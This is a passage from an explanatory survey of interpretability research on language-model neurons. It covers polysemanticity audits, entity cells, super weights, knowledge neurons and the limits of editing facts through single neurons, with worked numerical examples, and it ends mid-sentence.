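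For language models, Cammarata relies on what he calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The audits count "poles", the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Three years earlier, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started, which produced Bills and colleagues' descriptions, had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

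Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends from its first job to neighboring ones during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy" and went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

The 90% figure describes poles rather than whole neurons, which makes it less reassuring for targeted editing. Both poles of a neuron share one output vector, so changing that vector affects the jobs at both. If the two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, or two in total. The real situation is better for editing than this, because some neurons hardly use one of their poles.

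Cammarata acknowledges that the figure also depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing, and warns against taking any single score too seriously. A neuron for Donald Trump activates more weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with Trump, and a "Titanic" neuron does so for other voyages and steam engines. Someone trying to understand a network can reasonably treat these related topics as part of one job, but an edit meant only for the Titanic could still change what the model writes about steam engines.

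Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". OpenAI may have had a business interest, since it had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

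Specialists were less enthusiastic. *Media Monitor* lists several of the reactions that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but saw no significant change in the overall state of the field.

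Hilton's objection would hold even if the 90% figure were right. Listing what each neuron does is like listing a program's instructions, and someone could understand every instruction without knowing what the program does. Cammarata concedes that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Potts's complaint about a hunch was fair in October, when the evidence on language models was mostly audits and examples. Goodfire published a technical paper the next month.

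### Counting the roles of a neuron

In that paper, Tigges and colleagues tested three ways neurons could have turned out to be a bad unit of analysis: individual neurons might rarely do anything identifiable, they might respond to inputs too varied for a short description to cover, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when the neurons fire. The researchers used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small MLPs, called experts, in each block instead of one large MLP layer. A router picks a few experts for each token.

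They started by removing weak activations. At each layer and token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. If the loss was 2, for example, it would rise by 0.058, and the model would give the correct next token about 6% less probability on average ($e^{-0.058} \approx 0.94$). That is a small drop, but as Bushnaq warned about autoencoders, small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in training compute.

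inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, pointed out that the test left one component alone. The model also has a shared expert, which processes every token. Counting its neurons, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. If all of them compete in a single ranking, it needs 12% to stay within the same 2.9% rise.

The same reply repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so the number needed for each token went up.

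| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers cover everything the model does at a token, so a single fact should need far fewer neurons. They also don't measure whether a neuron does one job or many, since a neuron could be among the strongest on one token in a thousand and still do something different each time.

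In their second test, Tigges and colleagues took individual firings of a neuron and traced which earlier neurons had driven each one and which later neurons used its output. They then clustered these small circuits into "modes". Two passages on different subjects belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same role in both. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for the overwhelming majority of their causal effect, and the rest usually had only a few.

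This definition is more useful for understanding a model than for limiting an edit's side effects. In one of their examples, a neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. That mode hardly matters on average, but rewriting the neuron could noticeably change the model's answers about tornadoes. The researchers say that some neurons are polysemantic and that their results don't imply each neuron has only one meaning.

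In the third test, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A second model, given these descriptions, could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write passages that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Telling the right passages from random text is fairly easy, since most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado. An editor needs to find all the places where a neuron fires, which is harder. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the 5% error rate is the same whether or not it fires. The model would then wrongly flag about 50 passages for every one it flagged correctly.

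In a stricter version, the model had to simulate the neuron's activation token by token. The researchers removed the neuron, substituted the simulated activations where it had fired strongly, and found that this repaired 73% of the recoverable damage. This result ties the descriptions to the neuron's effect on the model, which the correlation scores of earlier projects did not do.

However, the neurons were most predictable at their most extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, whereas an edit to a neuron's output vector applies at every level of activation. If an editor changes the vector to promote "Istanbul", the neuron will also slightly promote it when it fires weakly, in contexts that no description of the neuron covers.

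Good descriptions also need to be compared with a meaningless baseline. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several common interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to an experiment in which a brain scanner appeared to find social emotions in a dead fish. Tigges and colleagues included random directions as a baseline in their study of modes, so they didn't rely on plausibility alone.

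Both the sparsity and the descriptions may depend on the text used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but asked which prompts and documents it used. The post suggests testing neurons on gibberish, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt itself. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same dependence on text in BERT. A collection of 10 billion tokens covers much more than theirs did, but it may still contain few of the unusual inputs on which an edited model would be most likely to behave unexpectedly.

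The router could also make neurons look more selective. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons seemed highly selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. In the model Goodfire studied, the choice of experts depends less on a token's identity, so this explanation may not apply.

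### What a neuron adds

Most research on this question starts from the inputs that make a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. A neuron that fires on many unrelated texts might add the same thing each time.

They read the output vectors with the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in July in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Geva and colleagues had multiplied output vectors directly by the unembedding matrix, a method that leaves out the effect of later layers. The J-lens accounts for those layers with a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes at one layer affect the model's later computation. Averaging Jacobians over many token positions gives one matrix per layer, which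 converts a vector at that layer into a list of tokens.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add very noisy gradients to the average, which makes the lists less accurate. The average can also hide differences between contexts, since the later layers may treat the same vector differently in different texts. Shone and Dunlap therefore tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

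Researchers found that a neuron's output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If each layer used its own code, a direction that meant "John" at layer 10 could mean something else at layer 20, and nobody could compare neurons across layers. The structure of a transformer makes this finding plausible, because a vector that one layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Someone editing the model can therefore search most layers at once for other neurons that promote the same answer.

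They also traced how the model recalls facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make it get a fact wrong, which supports the old view that facts are distributed. But most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to the fact. This is also true of Arora and colleagues' example, in which separate groups of neurons represent "Texas" and "say a capital" when the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Neurons like these are easy to interpret, but the model presumably uses them for many other questions about Texas and about capitals, so changing enough of them to alter one answer could also change those other answers.

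The most direct evidence on the number of jobs is their finding that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure doesn't count neurons that add different concepts at different times. A gated neuron can subtract its output vector as well as add it, and the two opposite directions can promote unrelated words, so the same neuron can add one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others.

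Whether a neuron does one job or many can depend on whether one looks at its inputs or its output. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps the model name both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. It has two unrelated jobs if judged by its inputs, but only one if judged by its output, which is to add "John". Choi and colleagues' automatic description of the neuron covers only when it fires and doesn't mention John.

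The sign of the activation also matters. When this neuron's gate is open, its other dot product is always negative, so the neuron subtracts its output vector. That vector points away from "John", so subtracting it promotes "John".

Suppose the gate product is 2 and the other product is −1.7 on both the password prompt and the Gospel prompt, which gives an activation of about −3, and that the neuron adds 1.5 to the logit of "John" in both cases. If "John" starts with a probability of 53% on each prompt, removing the neuron's direct contribution lowers it to 20% on each. An editor who did this to make the model forget the password cracker would also make it less likely to name the evangelist. No change to the output vector can avoid this, because the neuron adds the same vector in both contexts.

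Changing an input vector could separate the two. The residual stream differs between the prompts, so an editor can add a vector $\Delta$ to $w_{\text{in}}$ that cancels the neuron's response to one and leaves the other alone:

$$\Delta \cdot x_{\text{password}} = 1.7, \qquad \Delta \cdot x_{\text{Gospel}} = 0$$

The first condition raises the product from −1.7 to zero, so the neuron adds nothing on the password prompt. But the neuron processes every text the model reads, and $\Delta$ will have some effect on most other texts. Each context that the editor wants to protect adds another condition like the one for the Gospel. The vector has 4,096 entries, so it can exactly satisfy at most 4,095 such conditions if they are independent of one another and of the password prompt.

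Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector", meaning that the context determines when it acts and the vector determines what it adds. An editor who knew both would have seen that the Gospel was at risk, but the Gospel would still have shared its neuron with other uses of "John". Even a neuron that is easy to interpret, as this one is once someone looks at its output, can contribute to every sentence that calls for that name.

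## Can a single neuron decide what a model writes?

The best-known case of one unit controlling a language model's text is slightly older than the transformer. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network read one character at a time and carried 4,096 numbers, called units, forward from each character to the next. The researchers trained a sparse probe to detect sentiment and found that one unit tracked whether the review so far was positive or negative. Using that unit alone, they could classify film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units.

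The researchers then held the unit at 1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews. At 1, it wrote lines like "Best hammock ever!" At −1, every sample they printed contained complaints, but some also contained praise, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones. The unit set a review's overall tone, so it could not have been used to correct a single claim about a product.

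### Neurons for people and places

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked in transformers for much more selective MLP neurons, each firing for one particular person, place or thing. They call these "entity cells", after the old idea in neuroscience that a person might have a single brain cell that responds to their grandmother.

To find the cell for Donald Trump, they gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. Neurons differ in how active they usually are, so the researchers subtracted each neuron's average over 399 unrelated prompts and divided by its standard deviation. They ranked the neurons by a stability score based on the resulting values, $z$:

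$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{(\text{standard deviation of } z) + 10^{-6}}$$

A neuron scores well if it fires strongly and about equally on all prompts about the entity. If its values on two prompts are 10 and 12, the mean is 11 and the standard deviation is 1, so the score is 121. A neuron with values of 20 and 0 has a mean and standard deviation of 10, so it scores only 10. It probably responds to the rest of the prompt rather than to the name.

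However, the researchers used only two prompts per entity, and two values can be close by chance. A neuron with values of 3.00 and 3.02 scores about 906, far more than the one with 10 and 12, even though it fires much less strongly. The researchers acknowledge that using two prompts can make the results for individual entities unstable.

They applied this to 200 popular entities in seven models and got the clearest results in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with 28 layers. For 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in the first six layers. The search usually found the same neuron when they misspelled Barack Obama's name, wrote out "FBI" in full, or wrote "Paris" in other scripts, which wouldn't happen if the neuron merely detected a string of letters. After Alibaba trained the model further to follow instructions, 190 of the 200 entities still had the same top neuron.

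### What happens to Obama

The top neuron for Barack Obama is number 10,941 in layer 2. Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by a factor that they lowered in steps from 1 to −3, and measured how well the model recalled facts about him. Their recall score compares the log-probability of the right answer with the log-probability of that same answer when an unfamiliar name replaces Obama's. A score of 1 means normal recall, and 0 presumably means the model does no better than it would with the unfamiliar name.

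At a factor of −3, recall about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Trump only went from 1.0 to 0.996. To see what these scores mean, suppose the model normally gives the right answer a probability of 50%, and gives the same answer 1% after an unfamiliar name. The gap in log-probability is $\ln 50$, or 3.91. Keeping 12.3% of that gap leaves the answer about Obama at 1.6%:

$$0.01 \times e^{0.123 \times 3.91} \approx 0.016$$

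With a score of 0.996, the answer about Trump would still have a probability of 49%. So the effect is large and, at least compared with one other president, very selective.

The experiment shows that this neuron can block recall of facts about Obama. The researchers describe it as evidence that the neuron is necessary for recall, but the model might manage without it, because multiplying an activation by −3 does more than remove the neuron's contribution. Suppose the neuron adds 1 unit of some "Obama" direction to the residual stream and other neurons add 3 more. Setting the neuron to zero would leave 3 of the 4 units, and the model might recall everything as usual. At −3, the neuron subtracts 3 units and cancels what the others added.

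Of the 200 cells, 131 passed an automated version of this test, which required suppression to harm recall for the matching entity without making the model break down generally. The 69 that failed included the top neurons for George Washington, Berlin and China.

### Putting a person into a blank

Suppression can only show that a neuron interferes with an answer. A stronger test is whether a neuron can make the model give the answer when nothing in the prompt points to it. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?" At the X, they first supplied the model's average internal activity for many entities, to indicate that X was an entity without specifying which one. Then they changed the activation of a single neuron, the one associated with the missing entity.

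They scored a question as correct if the first token of a right answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens. By this measure, called pass@5, the model could answer 109 of the 262 questions about the 131 entities when the name was present. On those 109, the results without the name were:

| What the researchers put at the X | Questions passed |
|---|---|
| The average entity only | 1.8% |
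| The average entity plus another entity's cell | 1.8% |
| The average entity plus the right cell | 63.3% |

The right neuron recovered about 69 answers and a wrong one recovered 2. This is probably the best evidence so far that one neuron in a transformer can retrieve facts about a particular entity. Adding the next four neurons in the ranking helped with only one more entity.

The 63.3% figure is generous in two ways. Being among the five most probable tokens doesn't mean that the model would write the answer. The researchers also tried nine strengths for each entity, from 1 to 200, and kept the best. With $m$ for the cell's average activation over entities, $v$ for its usual activation on the missing one and $\alpha$ for the strength, they set the cell to

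$$m + \alpha\,(v - m)$$

A strength of 1 gives the neuron its usual activation for the entity. If a neuron averages 0 and normally reaches 5 for Obama, a strength of 200 sets it to 1,000, which it would never reach on real text. The researchers acknowledge that using the same strength for all entities would be a fairer test.

Other models gave weaker results. The next table shows how many cells passed the suppression test, and how many of their entities also passed a version of the injection test. An entity passed the injection test if injecting up to five neurons restored at least 30% of the answer's usual probability and clearly beat both controls.

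| Model | Passed suppression, of 200 | Also passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Injection worked for 38% of the entities in Qwen2.5-7B but for only 2.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. In OLMo-7B, suppressing a neuron also reduced recall about the entity used for comparison. Even in the newer Qwen3-8B, the Obama and Trump comparison was noisy enough that the researchers showed London and Paris instead. They suggest that the mix of training data might explain the differences between models, but they didn't test this. All 200 entities were popular, and a model may well have no dedicated neuron for an obscure village.

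### From an entity cell to an edit

Yona and colleagues changed the model's activations but not its weights. One could easily make the suppression permanent by multiplying the neuron's output vector by −3, but the injection has no equivalent weight change.

The permanent version would probably make Qwen2.5-7B bad at answering any question about Obama, including his birthplace, party and wife. That might be useful for removing the model's knowledge of him, but most edits aim to change one fact and keep the rest. To change only the name of Obama's wife, the researchers optimized a whole vector and added it to the residual stream at his name, rather than adjusting the cell. The optimization penalized changes to six other facts about him. They demonstrated this temporary change only on Obama.

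The cells aren't always specific to one entity. The full list gives the same neuron for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and both passed the suppression test. Japan shares a neuron with the Empire of Japan, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy. Comparing Obama with Trump can't reveal this overlap, because entities with similar names or close connections are the most likely to share a neuron. Several other cells that passed are for titles that are also ordinary words, such as *Up*, *Cars* and *Rent*. A permanent change to the neuron for *Rent* could easily affect what the model writes about housing.

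### Verbs and state capitals

Arora and colleagues started from a task instead of an entity. In their verb-agreement test, Llama-3.1-8B is given the start of a sentence, such as "The athlete that the managers like", and must rank "does" above "do". They used RelP to choose the neurons that mattered most, then checked that set in two ways.

The first check, faithfulness, keeps the chosen neurons running normally and fixes all the others at their average activations. Let $m$ be the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. Faithfulness is the share of the model's normal preference that survives:

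$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{chosen neurons only}} - m_{\text{no neurons}}}{m_{\text{full model}} - m_{\text{no neurons}}}$$

"No neurons" means that every neuron is fixed at its average. If the full model's logit for the right verb is 4 higher than for the wrong one, and this gap is 3.8 with the chosen neurons alone and 0 with no neurons, then faithfulness is 0.95. The second check, completeness, fixes the chosen neurons at their averages and lets all the others run. A good result is close to zero, since a high value would mean that the remaining neurons could do the task without the chosen ones.

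About 200 neurons, or 0.04% of the model's total, gave nearly perfect results on both checks. The completeness result is particularly useful because it addresses the problem with the Obama experiment. If many other neurons could have taken over, the model would still have preferred the right verb.

However, these neurons only need to account for the choice between singular and plural. The averages come from sentences of the same type, so the neurons outside the set can still carry information shared by those sentences, such as that a verb comes next. The test sentences also followed only four templates. The result is for a group of 200 neurons, so it doesn't show that any single neuron determines the verb.

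Their second task gives a better example of a single decisive neuron. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 50 questions of the same form as the one about the state containing Dallas. They then took the neuron with the highest attribution in the "say a capital" group, which is in layer 23, and scaled its activation from zero to twice its normal value. For most of the questions, this could flip the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The flip presumably happened toward the low end of the range, since the neuron promotes capitals.

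The neuron must have a large effect to switch the top answer. If "Austin" starts at 70% and "Texas" at 10%, the switch happens only once the logit of "Austin" falls by about 1.95 ($\ln 7$) relative to "Texas". Unlike the Obama cell, this neuron needed no negative multiples, so it has influence at or near activations that could occur in ordinary use.

A model that wrongly answers "Texas" has still worked out which state Dallas is in, but has failed to go on to the capital. The neuron seems to contribute to that last step, whichever state the question is about.

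### Parts that everything depends on

Some parts of a model have a much larger effect on its output than any entity cell, but they are useless for a targeted edit. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that setting a single number to zero in Llama-7B, an early model from Meta, stopped it from writing coherent text. This number, which they called a super weight, is one of the 4,096 entries in the output vector of neuron 7,003 in layer 2.

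The researchers measured the damage with perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Without the super weight, Llama-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and its average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. When they kept the super weight and removed the 7,000 largest other weights, perplexity rose only to 6.08 and accuracy was 69.2%.

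The super weight multiplies an activation that is already unusually large, which puts a huge number in one position of the residual stream, where it stays through the later layers. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the huge number by hand, the model recovered about two fifths of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways. One overall effect of the weight is to make very common words and punctuation less likely. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the model normally gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

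In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for critical neurons in 21 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They added noise to a model's input, ranked its units by how much their activations changed, and set the top units to zero one by one until perplexity rose at least tenfold. This took 3 to 45 units. They tested three models of about 70 billion parameters further, and in each one, removing 3 to 7 units reduced the scores on all seven benchmarks to zero.

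Most of these units are numbers in an MLP layer's summed output, not neurons, and some are probably the positions where super weights produce very large values. When Qin and colleagues zeroed hidden units inside the MLP layers instead, the damage was much smaller, but zeroing the top ten still raised the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, from 18 to 74.

They also asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B for the capital of France while removing its three critical units one after another. With one unit removed, "Paris" had a probability of 74%, and with two removed it had 46% and was still the top answer. With all three removed, its probability fell to 0.0005% and it ranked 30,698th. Removing all three also made the model answer "What is 2 + 2?" with a string of backslashes, so the effect was not specific to the capital of France, as testing that prompt alone might have suggested.

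The damage often depends on removing the units together. Llama-3.2-1B has four critical units, and removing any one of them raises perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5. Removing any three raises it to at most 24.9, but removing all four raises it to about 1.6 million.

Not every model is this fragile. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) tested candidate super weights in several mixture-of-experts models, and only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text without them. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the collapse in five models using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. Zeroing the largest weights in five other models had no measurable effect, so size alone doesn't identify super weights.

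They also asked whether the most important weights are a good place to change a model. They trained OLMo-1B on multiple-choice science questions, on which it began at 60.7%, and allowed only selected weights to change:

| Weights that could change | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| 100 "super weights" | 25.3% |
| 4,096 "super weights" | 26.3% |
| 4,096 random weights in the same matrices | 64.2% |
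| A coordinated change across those whole matrices | 68.8% |

Random guessing would score about 25%. Training the supposedly most important weights destroyed the model's ability to answer, while training random ones improved it slightly, though the random result comes from a single run. Yu and colleagues had identified only two super weights in OLMo-1B, so most of the weights trained under that label were probably just very large. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the most influential weights aren't necessarily the best ones to edit. Many other parts of the model rely on the exact values of these weights, so a change that helps with one question can ruin the answers to others.

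### Strong is different from specific

The strength of a link is how far changing a neuron moves the output of interest. Its specificity is how little the same change moves everything else. Measuring strength takes one prompt, or a few phrasings of it, whereas measuring specificity takes many other prompts, including closely related ones. Every combination of the two occurs in these experiments:

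| | Specific | General |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The Obama cell in Qwen2.5-7B. At a factor of −3, recall about Obama falls to 0.123 and recall about Trump stays at 0.996. | The super weight in Llama-7B. Zeroing it raises perplexity from 5.67 to 1,211. |
| Weak | Most entity cells in Llama-3.1-8B. Suppressing them harms recall about one entity, but in 35 of 40 cases injecting them doesn't restore it. | One critical unit in Llama-3.2-1B. Zeroing it alone raises perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5. |

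A targeted edit to one neuron requires that neuron's link to the output to be both strong and specific. Neurons with weak, specific links might still be useful if an editor can find enough of them and change them together. Neurons with general links are unsuitable, and those whose links are also weak are easy to include by mistake because each seems harmless when tested alone.

The two columns are a simplification, because specificity is a matter of degree and depends on the edit. The Obama cell is specific to one person but seems to affect many facts about him. The "say a capital" neuron is specific to one kind of question but affects the answers for many states. "The capital of Texas is Austin" combines one subject with one relation, so a neuron dedicated to that fact would have to respond to the combination but not to either part alone. Neither of these neurons does that, although "knowledge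 neurons" supposedly do.

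## Do "knowledge neurons" store facts?

Dai and colleagues coined the term "knowledge neuron" for a neuron that expresses a particular fact, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. Their paper also started research on editing facts neuron by neuron.

Whether these neurons store facts matters for editing the model. If a neuron stores the fact about Dublin, rewriting that neuron should change the model's answer however the question is phrased. If the neuron only strengthens an answer that comes from elsewhere in the model, the fact remains after the edit, and a different question may still elicit it.

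### How the search works

BERT fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. Dai and colleagues split each fact into a subject (Ireland), a relation (capital) and an answer (Dublin), and gave BERT prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". The prompts came from ParaRel, a collection of several expert-written phrasings for each relation. They covered 34 relations, with an average of nearly nine phrasings each, and every answer was a single word.

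For each fact, the search has four steps:

1. For each phrasing, score every neuron at the blank by integrated gradients, with the probability of the right answer as the output.
2. Keep the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score.
3. Of these, keep only the neurons that pass for a large share of the phrasings, at first 70%.
4. Raise or lower that share, five points at a time, until the facts in a relation have between two and five neurons on average.

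The third step is meant to remove neurons that respond to the wording. A neuron that matters only when the sentence begins with "The capital of" should drop out once other phrasings are included.

The search left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, most of them in the top layers. The fourth step guarantees a result of roughly that size, although the number is often taken to mean that BERT keeps a fact in about four neurons. Niu, Liu, Zhu and Penn repeated the search in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* and also counted the neurons with the share fixed at 70%, which gave an average of 0.17 neurons for a person's field of work and 29 for a person's place of death.

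The overlap between facts is better evidence that the neurons are specific. Two facts with different relations had 0.09 neurons in common on average, compared with 1.92 when Dai and colleagues picked neurons by activation. Two facts with the same relation had 1.23 in common, more than a quarter of each fact's neurons. For the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, those shared neurons may have more to do with capitals in general than with Dublin.

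Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on sentences from the web. When a sentence contained both the subject and the answer, and they blanked out the answer, the neurons' average activation was 0.485. When it contained only the subject, and they blanked out a random word, the average was 0.019. So the neurons respond to more than the subject's name, even in sentences that weren't written for the experiment. But the two sets of sentences differ in which word is missing. A neuron that fires whenever "Dublin" fits the blank, whether or not the sentence is about Ireland, would give the same result.

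### Two trial edits

Dai and colleagues found that setting a fact's neurons to zero cut the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. They then tried two lasting edits.

To replace one answer with another, they changed the output vector of each of the fact's neurons. With $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ for the embeddings of the two answers, the new output vector was

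$$w_{\text{out}} - e_{\text{old}} + 8\,e_{\text{new}}$$

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" tested its edits on ten facts per relation and made the same change to random neurons for comparison. To protect other facts with the same relation, it excluded any neuron shared by at least 10% of the facts with that relation.

| Result of the edit | Knowledge neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
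| The old answer is no longer the top prediction | 48.5% | 4.7% |
| The new answer is the top prediction | 34.4% | 0.0% |

About a third of the edits worked, and another 14% removed the old answer without replacing it with the new one. Dai and colleagues report that the edits did little harm to BERT's other predictions.

Editing about four neurons succeeded 34% of the time, which is impressive but doesn't show that those neurons held the old fact. The edit writes the new word into each neuron's output, so it can work through any neuron that is active enough on the prompt.

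The neurons picked by activation would have been a better control than random ones. Their average activation on web sentences containing the fact was 2.47, so the edit would add about 20 times the new word's embedding through each (8 × 2.47), compared with about 4 times through a knowledge neuron (8 × 0.485). Editing them might well install the new answer more often. But their average activation on random text is almost as high, at 2.24, so the edit would promote the new answer nearly everywhere. The advantage of knowledge neurons may therefore be that they fire mainly on text expressing the fact, which is useful for editing whether or not they store anything.

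In their second trial, Dai and colleagues tried to erase four entire relations that often involve private information. For each relation, they zeroed the output vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often across its facts.

| Erased relation | Perplexity on that relation | Perplexity on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | 120.3 → 121.6 |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | 143.6 → 149.5 |
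| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | 120.1 → 125.3 |
| Work location | 58 → 140 | 138.0 → 151.9 |

The damage fell mostly on the intended relation, but "erase" overstates the effect. Before the citizenship edit, perplexity was 28, which corresponds to a typical probability of 1/28, or 3.6%, for the right answer. The edit lowered that to 2.6%, so BERT retained much of its information about citizenship. For birthplaces, the typical probability was only 0.07% before the edit and 0.03% after it, so BERT had little information about them to begin with. Dai and colleagues presented both trials as a proof of concept and left precise editing for future work.

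### A neuron for plurals

Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar instead of facts. In "Carl cures ___ horses", the blank takes "those" and not "that" because "horses" is plural. They searched BERT for the neurons behind this choice, using 1,000 sentences and 283 combinations of a noun with "this", "that", "these" or "those".

The search identified the same neuron for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". Setting it to zero also made plural words that were not part of the search, such as "two", "both" and "several", less likely, and most singular words more likely. The search found about as few neurons for grammar as for facts, and they were in the same top layers. A compact set of neurons is therefore not a sign of a stored fact, since the search also finds one for a rule of grammar.

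Niu and colleagues doubt that the neuron represents even the rule. Zeroing it also made "scattered" less likely, and "scattered" can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", though it occurs more often with plurals. They conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to appear together. This seems a little too strong, since a neuron that represented plural meaning perfectly could also promote a word that usually comes before a plural. Either way, editing the neuron to change a grammatical choice would also change how often the model writes "scattered".

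Intervening on the plural neuron changed BERT's word probabilities substantially but rarely changed which word it ranked higher. In the basic test, BERT ranked the correct word higher in every sentence before the intervention and in 94.8% of sentences afterwards. This drop of 5.2 percentage points was the largest effect on any of the four tests that Niu and colleagues list.

Edits to knowledge neurons for facts have the same weakness. Niu and colleagues cite reliability scores that Yao and colleagues had measured on two standard collections of test edits:

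| Model | ZsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| T5-XL | 22.51% | 47.86% |
| GPT-J | 11.34% | 1.66% |

Of the two models, GPT-J is more relevant to today's chatbots because, like them, it generates text from left to right. The edit succeeded on fewer than 2% of the CounterFact facts in GPT-J. Niu and colleagues also found that suppressing grammar neurons had less effect in Llama-2-7B than in the smaller GPT-2, and suggest that each neuron matters less in a larger model.

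### One fact, several phrasings

If a neuron stores a fact, the search should find the same neuron for every phrasing of that fact. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this in GPT-2, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They searched for each phrasing separately and gave each fact a consistency score:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{neurons found for more than one phrasing}}{\text{neurons found for any phrasing}}$$

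Suppose a fact has three phrasings, and the search finds 20 different neurons in total, two of them for more than one phrasing. The score is 2/20, or 0.1. The measure is lenient, since a neuron counts as consistent even if the search finds it for only two phrasings out of nine.

Chen and colleagues called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a cutoff. In Llama-3-8B, 77% of facts were inconsistent under all three search methods they tried, including Dai and colleagues', compared with 42% in GPT-2. These percentages depend on the cutoff, but the scores were low throughout. With Dai and colleagues' method, the average for Llama-3-8B works out at about 0.05 over all facts, and even the "consistent" ones averaged only 0.16.

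All three methods build on integrated gradients, so some of the disagreement between phrasings could be noise in the scores. Chen and colleagues therefore also zeroed the output weights of the neurons they had found. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

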